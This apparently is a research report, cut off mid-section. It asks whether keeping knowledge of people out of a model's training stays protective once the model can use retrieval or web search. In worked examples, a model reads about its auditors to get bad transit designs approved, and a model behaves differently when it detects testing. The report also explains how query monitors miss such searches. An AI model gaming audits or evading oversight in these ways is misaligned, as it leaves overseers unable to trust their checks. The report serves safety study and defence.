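# Whether retrieval and web search give back the knowledge of humans that a model's training left out

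## Models trained without knowledge of people, and what retrieval adds

Large language models learn by predicting text, nearly all of it written by people, so they also learn a great deal about how people reason, what persuades them, and how their companies and families work. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm, have suggested building powerful systems without this knowledge. A developer would leave material about people out of the training data and train on subjects such as mathematics and engineering instead. This report calls the result a restricted model. The researchers hope it could design a railway or a protein but would be poorly equipped to manipulate its users or guess how they will check its work.

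Data curation, which means choosing or filtering training data so that a model does not learn certain things, already has a narrower use than removing knowledge of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as an effective way to limit what models learn about mounting cyber or biological attacks. Even this is hard to do well, because a filter has to catch most of the unwanted material, keep the rest, run efficiently on web-scale data and handle many languages. Filtering out people is probably much harder, because they appear on almost every web page, unlike instructions for attacks, which are on only a small share.

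Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. When in use, the model also draws on its context, which is the text it is given, such as instructions, the user's question and any documents. Many systems can add to this context by retrieval, fetching text from a document store, files or the web. A model trained without knowledge of people could therefore still read about them if it had a search tool. People disagree about how much protection leaving that knowledge out of training would then provide.

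### Why keep an AI ignorant of people

The main reasons for training models without knowledge of people come from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Most practical safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers were designing systems to infer them from what people say, choose and approve of. A human model is any representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They worry that such a model captures what people approve of after a limited look, which can differ from what they would want on reflection. A system that optimises hard for approval may therefore produce outcomes that people would not want on reflection.

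Suppose a developer asks an advanced AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. The developer is not certain that the AI is safe, so they first test it in a sandbox on data for an invented city, then for some stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant would be more willing to go ahead with the real city if the AI had no human model. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about its judges could hardly produce a design that looks good unless the design is good or the AI got lucky. If the AI models its judges, it could also produce a design that appeals to them without being good.

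Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and human auditors pass 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about auditors, the flaws in its bad designs are unrelated to what auditors tend to miss, so suppose only 10% of the bad designs pass. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If a decent model of its auditors raises the share of bad designs that pass to 80%, the probability drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), about 53%, even though the auditors work exactly as before. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. When the AI has a model of humans, its outputs share more information with the auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material, so that a high mark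 mostly shows skill at passing exams.

Leaving out the human model does not entirely remove the pressure towards designs that win approval. Developers who reject odd designs and debug the system until its designs stop looking odd are selecting for designs that pass their review. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval during every run.

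The audit argument is strongest where a person's opinion is the only check available, and much weaker where the check is mechanical. A computer-checked proof is valid or invalid whatever the prover knows about its readers, so the gain from ignorance of people seems small in pure mathematics. The argument applies better to transit systems and to most plans whose results take years to appear.

Their other main argument is that knowledge of human preferences makes mistakes in building the system more dangerous. The first advanced AI will probably differ somewhat from its intended design, so similar designs should be safe too. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, the result is far worse when the objective concerns human welfare than when it concerns puzzles. A good psychological model also makes manipulation much easier, including hiding activity from developers and breaking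 into systems they thought secure, because it helps to predict the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model against them. Even if a system had human values exactly right, outsiders could threaten the things it values. They add two more speculative concerns, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer ("mind crime", in Nick Bostrom's phrase) and that a system built to predict goal-directed people is slightly more likely to develop goal-directed parts of its own.

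Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers another possible benefit of withholding knowledge of people. An AI trained to answer questions may learn to predict what a human would say, which earns the same reward as answering honestly as long as the humans are right. If the AI cannot predict humans, honest answering may be easier to learn. Christiano still argued against relying on this, partly because it looked like "security through obscurity", since the method is safe only while an increasingly sophisticated system fails to discover a fixed set of facts. A search tool would give the system a way to look for those facts.

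Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive, and they conceded that human models are hard to avoid, if only because the tasks people set carry traces of those people.

### STEM AI

The following year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) included a more concrete design called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and uses transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal computations, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside these subjects. Hubinger expected the main benefit to be that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

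The safety condition here concerns what the model thinks about. The choice of training data is only a means of meeting that condition, and the transparency tools are there because it might fail. This matters once the model can search, because the condition has to hold during every run, not just when the developer chooses the training data. A STEM model that is working through a web page on its users' habits may be violating the condition, however clean its training data were.

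Hubinger did not think this condition was sufficient, even for a model with no search tool. A model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still build another model that considers things outside it. Hubinger therefore also wanted developers either to try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or to make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning that it picks outputs by some fixed standard and not by their consequences in the world. Hubinger hoped that both safeguards would be easier to enforce in a model that does not represent people, because modelling an agent may push a system towards becoming one.

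Leaving out knowledge of people makes a system narrower. Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could justify the effort, but a STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology, including the technology for building AI, without matching progress in making AI safe.

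### What the training data would leave out

The excluded knowledge is of three kinds, psychological, social and operator, and proposals differ in how much of each they would remove. Psychological information is about individual minds, for example that people who have just seen a number tend to pull their own estimates towards it. Social information is about how people deal with one another and how their institutions work, for example that a junior engineer will often hesitate to contradict a senior one in a review meeting. Operator information is about the particular people and organisations that build, run, test or judge the model, such as which tests a company runs before it releases anything.

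STEM AI would exclude all of this. A proposal that circulated among alignment researchers in 2023 would exclude only operator information, meaning documents about the models' inner workings and about the methods developers use to find and correct misbehaviour. The rationale was that a model needs specific knowledge to deceive competent overseers, including that it is in training, what the overseers are looking for and how testing differs from real use, and that it would struggle to work these things out from scratch. A developer who wanted help with safety research could add the missing documents, under close watch, after the model had passed its safety checks.

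This gives up far less than STEM AI, since it keeps nearly everything else on the web in the training data. It also achieves less, because a model trained this way would still know plenty about human psychology, so the argument about independent audits would apply to it almost unchanged.

Operator information is close to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls situational awareness, a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its deployment setting. A model with this ability can produce different outputs when it is being tested than when it is in use. Leading models, whose training had no such restriction, are starting to show this ability reliably in experiments by developers and outside evaluators. Research on whether it can be prevented is at an early stage.

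How quickly each kind of information goes out of date matters for a model that can search. Anchoring, the pull of a number on people's estimates, doesn't change from year to year, and many textbooks describe it. A company's current tests may be newer than any training data, so even a model trained with knowledge of people would have to look them up.

### One retrieval, step by step

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced. It needs some preparation. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with passages on similar subjects lying close together. A database stores the vectors. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented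 Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, give a small financial example of what happens next:

1. A user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024.
2. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, which serves as the query. (A web search engine would take a string of words instead.)
3. The database returns the stored passages whose vectors lie closest to the query. Here it returns three: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich.
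4. Software places the three passages in the model's context, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the context only.
5. The model answers that revenue rose by 25%.

The retriever ranks passages by similarity and returns the top three even if they are irrelevant, so it included the passage about Zurich, which has no bearing on the question. A restricted model given this question about percentages would therefore have received a fact about an organisation.

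Lewis and colleagues wrote the procedure as a formula, and it shows where data curation acts. For a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ runs over the $k$ retrieved passages, $\eta$ stands for the retriever's weights, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model that writes the answer. Each passage contributes to the answer in proportion to how well it matches the question. Curating the main model's training data limits what $\theta$ can hold but doesn't affect the passages or $\eta$. The retriever's embedding model has its own training data, which may well contain a lot about people.

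Lewis and colleagues tested how far retrieved passages can determine a model's answers by keeping its weights fixed and switching between two document stores, one built from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and the other from that of December 2018. They asked about 82 positions of national leadership that had changed hands in between, with questions such as who the president of Peru was. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 store, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store. When store and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or 4%. So retrieval can supply new facts about people to a model whose training did not include them. But this was an ordinary model whose training text had mentioned many presidents, so it needed only a name. The test did not cover a model without the concept of a president.

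The same work contrasts "closed-book" systems, which answer from their weights alone, with "open-book" systems, which can look things up. On a widely used set of factual questions, the best closed-book system, with 11 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer 36.6% of the time. The retrieval system scored 44.5%, with only 400 million weights in the part that wrote the answers. For restricted models, the useful comparison is between the same model's answers to the same questions without help (closed-book) and with a text that contains the answer (open-book).

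A single answer can also combine stored and retrieved knowledge. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the retrieved passages influenced which novel it mentioned. Once it had generated the first word of the title, it could complete the rest from its weights. A model trained without knowledge of people would lack that stored knowledge whenever the subject was people.

### Agents that choose their own queries

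In the financial example, a developer had fixed the collection in advance, and one question led to one search. A browsing agent searches repeatedly and decides at each turn what to do next. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the full content of one page. The agent chooses each action based on the original question and everything it has done and read so far, so a page it reads at the third step can shape the query it writes at the fourth.

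Suppose a restricted model is working on the transit design. It searches for the minimum safe distance between trains and opens a regulator's report. The report cites an accident inquiry, so the model looks that up and finds forty pages of testimony on why a tired driver misread a signal. Each step was sensible, but nobody had planned for the model to read about human error. Real agents probably stray further. Yu and colleagues' catalogue of faults includes a "rabbit hole trap", in which an agent spends several steps in a row on pages of little relevance.

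Commercial products work similarly. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude decides when to search, and one listed reason is to find information about specific people and organisations that may have changed. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. In the basic version, every search result goes into the context, though much of it may be irrelevant. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run code to filter the results. This should reduce accidental reading but would do little to prevent deliberate reading, since the model writes the filter. Developers can also cap the number of searches and allow or block particular sites.

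*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that deep research systems, which plan an investigation and write it up as a report, draw on local files and other tools as well as the web, and keep a working memory as they go. A system could easily come across information about its operator in the operator's own files.

### Learning from the context

A model can do more with retrieved text than copy facts out of it. In in-context learning, a model uses information or examples in its context without any change to its weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) credits GPT-3 with the first systematic demonstration of this in large language models. For example, a model given a few English words and their French translations in the prompt will translate a new word. Similarly, a model that reads twenty of an auditor's past verdicts might pick up the pattern behind them.

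The line between weights and context is also less sharp than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the block from which these models are built, in which an attention layer (the part that draws on the surrounding text) feeds into an ordinary neural network whose first layer has weights $W$. Write $A(x)$ for the output of the attention layer on an input $x$ alone, and $A(C, x)$ for its output when the context $C$ is present. Processing $x$ with the context then gives exactly the same result as processing it without the context, but with $W$ replaced by $W + \Delta W$, where

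$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^{2}}$$

Reading a text is equivalent to a small, temporary edit of the weights, although the stored weights don't change. A model whose weights contain nothing about people can therefore behave, while a text is in its context, like a model with slightly different weights. But the edit is specific to the input and narrow, because it is a rank-one matrix that changes $W$ in only one direction. The result does not imply that reading a psychology textbook is as good as training on it, and the accompanying experiments concern simple linear functions, which are far simpler than human behaviour.

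### The weight guarantee and the system guarantee

A developer who has trained a restricted model might therefore be making either of two claims. The weight guarantee is that the model's weights hold little of the excluded knowledge. The stronger system guarantee is that the model, together with its tools, behaves as if it lacked that knowledge. The two are nearly equivalent for a model with no access to outside text, but a model with a search tool can meet the first and fail the second. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, lacked hazardous biology knowledge in their weights but could still use it when it appeared in their context.

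Closed-book tests bear on the guarantee about what a model's weights contain. Failing every question about human psychology is the intended result for a restricted model, but it isn't evidence about what the same model would do with a browser. To learn that, a developer needs open-book tests or, better, tests in which the model has to find the text itself.

A single part is easier to test than a whole system, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises AI governance in general for inferring the safety of a system from the security of one component. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out a gap of this kind in the safety argument, because a misaligned AI without situational awareness could still do harm if its surroundings supplied the information it was supposed to lack.

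Most of the reasons for wanting an AI to be ignorant of people call for the system guarantee. Auditors who approve a bad transit design are just as badly off whether the AI learned about their blind spots in training or from a web page. Hubinger's sandbox condition also concerns what the model thinks while it runs, wherever the material came from. A developer who has the weight guarantee would get the system guarantee only by showing either that the model's searches return little excluded knowledge, or that a model that never learned about people can't do much with the results.

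## The view that read access cancels the guarantee

On the most pessimistic view, a restricted model with a search tool keeps no protection. If it can look up how people think and how its auditors work, then for safety purposes this is equivalent to having learned it in training. *Thoughts on Human Models* lends this view some support. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the whole system to be independent of information about humans, and a search tool is part of the system. They also thought that if human models are a bad idea, developers should decide early in the design to avoid them completely. With a search tool, the model instead makes that choice while it is running, each time it sends a query.

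### "UnUnlearning"

The closest published argument is about unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, so that people could withdraw their data, and later proposed it for removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is not enough on its own for this second purpose. At best, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, which is also what the developer of a restricted model is trying to build. So if the argument works against perfect unlearning, it should also work against data curation.

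Proponents of this view define knowledge as any information available to the model, whether stored in its weights, contained in its context or retrievable. By this definition, a model with a web browser knows everything on the open web before it runs a search. This makes the pessimistic view true by definition, but it won't persuade anyone who distinguishes having access to information from having learned it. Their account of how a model can rebuild a missing concept is more substantial.

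Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, concepts built from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that a model can't reason about tigers. The model still has "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which are also part of the zebra concept. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but that would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

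This is "ununlearning", and their definition covers knowledge that a model never learned as well as knowledge that a developer removed. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, they expect that with a suitable prompt

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

so the cleaned model gives much the same outputs as the original. In their weapons example, a developer deletes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and a model with enough chemistry and reasoning skill works out a recipe. They conclude that developers must also filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

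Shumailov and colleagues argue from concepts and report no experiment. They also concede that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description.

Two later experiments support the part about leftover knowledge. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model that had never trained on certain questions about invented authors still gave the right information in a considerable portion of its answers, possibly because those questions resembled others in its training. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning made a model much less certain that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm with the company Brookfield Office Properties, and that company with owning Brookfield Place, and a second model could infer the missing fact from these links. In both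 experiments the leftover knowledge was in the weights, and a search tool would give a model more information to combine with it.

The tiger example applies best to operator information. Suppose a model knows ordinary psychology and office life but has never seen a document about its developer's tests. It has all the axioms it needs, and a single page listing the tests would supply the rest. For a STEM-only model, many of the axioms are part of the excluded knowledge. Developers keep chemistry in a model because it has many harmless uses, but a model can predict how proteins fold without understanding why someone wants to look competent in front of a manager. Technical subjects still provide some substitutes. Game theory has agents with goals and beliefs, and statistics has biased estimators, so a text could explain anchoring to such a model as an estimator that starts from an arbitrary number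 and corrects too little.

People who write on the web also differ from the adversary in *UnUnlearning*, who already understands the forbidden concept and can word the prompt to suit the model. They write about people for other people, so they leave out whatever any reader would know. A restricted model would have to do without that knowledge or find a textbook that supplies some of it.

### Reading compared with training

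For some kinds of fact, a model seems to do better with the text in its context than after training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a Gemini model the same invented facts in two ways, either by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or by placing them in its context. One set described fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model could almost never pick the right name when it saw only the description. With all the sentences in its context, it was nearly always right.

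They also took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Reading beat fine-tuning again, but by a smaller margin. Reading hardly helped when the text contained only one fact about a category. So a model might use a fact about its operator more flexibly after reading it than after training on it. But these models already had many concepts, including categories and family trees. And an ordinary model learns about people from a huge amount of text that repeats the same things in many wordings, which teaches it much better than a short period of fine-tuning would.

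Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a result less favourable to reading. They used artificial languages, in which a fixed grammar generates strings of symbols, so that the material could not have been in any model's earlier training. They gave eighteen open models example strings, either through fine-tuning or in context, and tested whether the models then assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to faulty ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. Results from in-context learning also varied much more between models. Human behaviour is probably more like a grammar, which has to be inferred from many cases, than like a list of film directors, so reading twenty of an auditor's verdicts may well teach a model less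 than training on thousands would.

Dherin and colleagues found that reading is equivalent to a temporary edit of the weights. This can't settle how much a restricted model would learn by reading, because the equivalence holds whether or not the model has understood the page. The finding therefore favours the pessimistic view less than it might seem to. Dherin and colleagues also show that the edit builds up as the model takes in more text, in steps with the same algebraic form as those of ordinary training, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written in this form, so the likeness is weaker than it sounds. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the equivalence to more realistic versions of the network and checks it on simple linear problems.

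### The argument in terms of information

Mutual information allows a more exact version of the pessimistic view. Kumar and Garrabrant used the concept informally in their argument about audits, and they also wanted a system's knowledge to share little information with human preferences. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero if the two are independent. $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the average reduction when one already knows $Z$.

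Let $W$ be the model's weights, $Q$ the task it receives, $D$ the text it retrieves and $H$ the facts about people that the developer wants to keep from it. Then

$$I(W,Q,D;H) = I(W,Q;H) + I(D;H \mid W,Q)$$

The left-hand side is everything that the weights, task and retrieved text together reveal about people. $I(W,Q;H)$ is what the weights and task reveal before the model has read anything. Data curation reduces this term by making $W$ less informative. It can't always reduce it to zero, because the task also carries information. For example, a request for a mass transit system reveals that large numbers of people travel across cities. $I(D;H \mid W,Q)$ is what the retrieved text adds. The developer can't limit this term through training, because other people wrote the text.

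The equation is the chain rule of mutual information, a textbook identity, which this report applies to the concerns in *Thoughts on Human Models*. It is not a published theorem about restricted models.

Suppose $H$ is whether a company tests its models again after release, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, so $H$ carries one bit of information. An ordinary model that learned the answer in training has $I(W,Q;H) = 1$, and a page containing the answer adds nothing. A restricted model starts at 0 and gains one bit from the same page, so both models have one bit after reading. The page adds more for the restricted model because curation kept the answer out of its training.

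Training can still affect which text the model retrieves, because the model writes its own queries. A model whose training left out auditors may be less likely to search for them. That could lower the average amount of excluded knowledge in $D$, but it wouldn't guarantee that $D$ contains none. In the earlier example, the model searched for the minimum safe distance between trains and found testimony about a tired driver.

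The data processing inequality, another textbook result, connects all this to the guarantee. It states that no computation can increase the information that its inputs carry about something else. If $Y$ is the model's output, and facts about people can affect it only through $W$, $Q$ and $D$, then

$$I(Y;H) \le I(W,Q,D;H)$$

Without retrieval, the right-hand side is $I(W,Q;H)$, which gives a strong guarantee. If the weights and the task contain almost no information about the auditors, even a very capable model can't fit its designs to their blind spots, except by luck. (Any feedback from the auditors counts as part of $Q$.) A search tool raises the bound by $I(D;H \mid W,Q)$, which the developer can't calculate from the training data. In this sense read access cancels the guarantee, because the developer can no longer infer a limit on what the outputs reflect from a fact about training.

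Even a small amount of extra information can matter. If an auditor checks for all but one of 1,024 possible faults, ten bits are enough to identify the one the auditor skips.

### What reading could do to an audit

In a hypothetical example, a restricted model produces 100 transit designs, of which 10 are good. The auditor passes 90% of the good designs (9) and 10% of the 90 bad ones (9), so half of the 18 approved designs are good.

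Now the model uses its search tool to read about the auditor, starting with published guidance and past decisions. It learns which faults the auditor tends to miss, and 54 of its bad designs (60%) now pass. The auditor still passes 9 good designs, so only 9 of the 63 approved designs are good, or about 14%.

A design picked at random from the 100 has a 10% chance of being good, so approval is now nearly worthless as evidence that a design is good. The auditor's verdict used to provide 0.21 bits of information about whether a design was good, and now it provides 0.03. Someone who saw only the verdicts would notice that many more designs were passing and might mistake this for progress.

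The 60% is an assumption, and other values give different results:

| Share of bad designs that pass | Designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 50% |
| 20% | 27 | 33% |
| 40% | 45 | 20% |
| 60% | 63 | 14% |
| 90% | 90 | 10% |

The first increases in the pass rate of bad designs do much of the damage. An increase from 10% to 20% causes a drop of 17 percentage points, while an increase from 60% to 90% causes a drop of only 4. When good designs are rare, a model could spoil the audit while using only a small part of what it had read.

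### Available information and used information

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a text contains to what a model does with it. Mutual information doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

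Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods available to a particular reader. For a text $D$ and facts $H$ it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(D \to H) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](H)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[D](H)\big]$$

Here $f[D](H)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the true facts when given the text, and $f[\varnothing](H)$ is the probability it assigns without the text. Taking $-\log$ turns each probability into a penalty that is smaller when the probability is higher. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\inf$ gives the lowest average penalty that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. Usable information is how far this lowest average penalty falls when the reader gets the text. It equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible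 method, and it is about zero for an encrypted message and a reader without the key.

This gives defenders of restricted models a good reply. Training doesn't limit what $D$ contains, but it helps determine which methods a model can run, and so how much it can get out of $D$. For example, a model with no concept of tiredness may learn almost nothing from forty pages of testimony about a tired driver.

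The reply has a limit, though, because usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. A computation such as decryption can increase it. Similarly, reading an introduction to psychology first may let a model use information in the testimony that it couldn't use otherwise, and an agent that can run twenty searches has many chances to find a text that helps in this way.

Experiments confirm that ordinary models leave a lot of available information unused. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on material absent from training, such as the laws of an invented country, with everything necessary provided in the context. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models. In many failures, the model had ignored something in the context. The models did worst, averaging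 11.8%, when they had to discover a rule from data or reason inside a simulated environment. Working out an auditor's habits from past decisions also requires discovering a rule from data.

These scores probably understate what the models took in, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. When it missed just one requirement, it usually missed a local rule, such as a prescribed label, and less often a fact. Having the model list the rules in the context before answering, then check its draft against the list, raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. An audit has no such all-or-nothing standard, so a model that misses a quarter of what it could have learned about an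 auditor may still get many more bad designs approved.

The gap can also shrink. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, September 2026) reported that the best of the models it compared scored 27.6% on the same tasks. The team also trained a much smaller model on about 10,000 exercises in answering questions from documents, with names and numbers altered so that the model could not rely on memory. Its score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, while its scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. The documents included technical standards and game manuals. A developer might well give a restricted model similar training to make it better at engineering, and this could also make it better at using texts about people, without adding any knowledge of people to its weights.

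That improvement might not carry over fully. *CL-bench Life* (2026) applies the same kind of test to group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behaviour, which are much closer to what a model would read about people. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. The AllSpark Team's small model also improved on these tasks, but only from 8.4% to 13.8%. All these models had learned about people in training, so a restricted model would presumably do even worse.

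Even information that a model can use may do no harm. The data processing inequality gives an upper bound on how much the outputs reflect about people, and the actual amount may be far lower. Mutual information also doesn't measure how harmful a fact is, so a regulator's office hours may count for as many bits as an auditor's blind spot. In the invented audit, bad designs passed more often because the model used what it had read to win approval. A model could read the same pages and use them only to put its report in the auditor's preferred format. Whether it would also use them to win approval depends on what its training rewarded, which the equations don't include.

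The pessimistic view is most convincing for a model that lacks only operator information, because it would understand a page about its developer's tests as soon as it found one. If a model also lacks knowledge of psychology, whether the view holds depends much more on how well the model can understand the page.

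## The view that ignorance in the weights keeps its value

A developer can accept that a search tool gives a restricted model information about people and still think that curating the training data was worthwhile. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that online retrieval limits the guarantees that changes to training can provide on their own. But a developer doesn't have to rely on training alone. If a model gets its knowledge of people as text during a run, the developer can read, check and remove that text, and can't do any of these with knowledge in the weights.

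### Text that a developer can read

The equation for the pessimistic view divided a model's information about people into two parts, $I(W,Q;H)$ for the weights and the task, and $I(D;H \mid W,Q)$ for the retrieved text. In an ordinary model the first part is large, and nobody can yet read it out of billions of weights. A restricted model has little information of that kind, so most of its information about people is in $D$, which is plain text that software can save as the model reads it. Twenty searches might produce a few hundred pages, which a person or another model could review.

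A log also lets a developer run a test that is hardly possible with weights. Suppose a restricted model produces designs for some practice tasks, and 60% of the designs the developer knows to be bad pass the audit. The developer sees in the log that the model read a page about the auditor's past decisions. The developer can run the same tasks again without that page, and if the share drops to 10%, the page was responsible. With an ordinary model, the developer would have to train a new one without the page or any other text that teaches the same thing.

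The model's queries are informative too. An ordinary model that already knows what auditors overlook can use that knowledge without leaving a trace. A restricted model would have to look it up, perhaps by searching for "faults that transit auditors miss". Designing a railway doesn't require that query, so it would be a warning sign even before the model read the results.

The warning depends on someone recognising the query. The transit model's query was only about the distance between trains, but it led to text about a tired driver. A search for the standards a design must meet would return many of the same pages as a search for what auditors check. Suppose 20 of a project's 10,000 queries are attempts to learn the auditor's blind spots, and a monitoring program flags 90% of those along with 2% of the innocent ones. It flags about 218 queries, of which 18 are real attempts. A reviewer could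 read them all, but about 11 in 12 would be false alarms, and the program would miss two real attempts.

### When access ends

Reading retrieved text doesn't change the model's weights, so if the developer switches off the search tool and clears the context, the model is as ignorant as before. A developer could therefore have one copy of the model search for engineering data, and have a fresh copy without a search tool produce the design from a table of figures that the developer has checked. Mistakes are also easier to correct. If a description of the company's tests turns up in the document store, the developer can delete it, and later runs won't have it. The developer would have to retrain the model or rely on unlearning if the description had been in the training data.

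Information from retrieved text can outlast the run, though. Many agents keep notes or a memory file, and a single line saying that reviewers seldom check ventilation may preserve the only useful part of forty pages. The model's work can also preserve information. A design that fits an auditor's blind spots still fits them after the developer deletes every page that shaped it, and a later copy of the model that uses the design as a template benefits without having read anything about auditors.

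Further training is the most lasting way for excluded knowledge to return. Developers often train agents on records of their own successful runs. If those records include the retrieved pages, training moves the excluded knowledge from the context into the weights. How quickly this would happen depends on how deep the model's original ignorance is, which researchers have so far measured mainly for weapons and medicine.

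### How deep filtered ignorance goes

In an experiment at Anthropic, filtering the training data removed only a third of the little that a model measurably knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to find and remove text about these weapons, and trained models from scratch with and without that text. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. They call this a 33% reduction because the difference of 2.9 percentage points is a third of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code or prose. The experiment did not test how much of the loss prompting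 or fine-tuning could reverse.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble defining what the filter should remove. Their most accurate classifier on test documents was a large model given a written definition of harmful content. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the remaining documents did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on everything. They suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a short prompt, and that their artificial test documents differed from real ones. "Material about people" would probably be even harder to define.

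Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, produced much deeper ignorance. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology by filtering individual tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. About 77% of the documents in their collection contained at least one medical token, but only half the tokens in the documents that their classifier called medical were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore misses some medical text and throws away a lot of other text. The more effective of their two methods replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

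The effect of filtering out tokens was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was one 7,000th of the computation used to train the filtered model. When whole documents were removed instead, it was about one 30th. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed only a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects.

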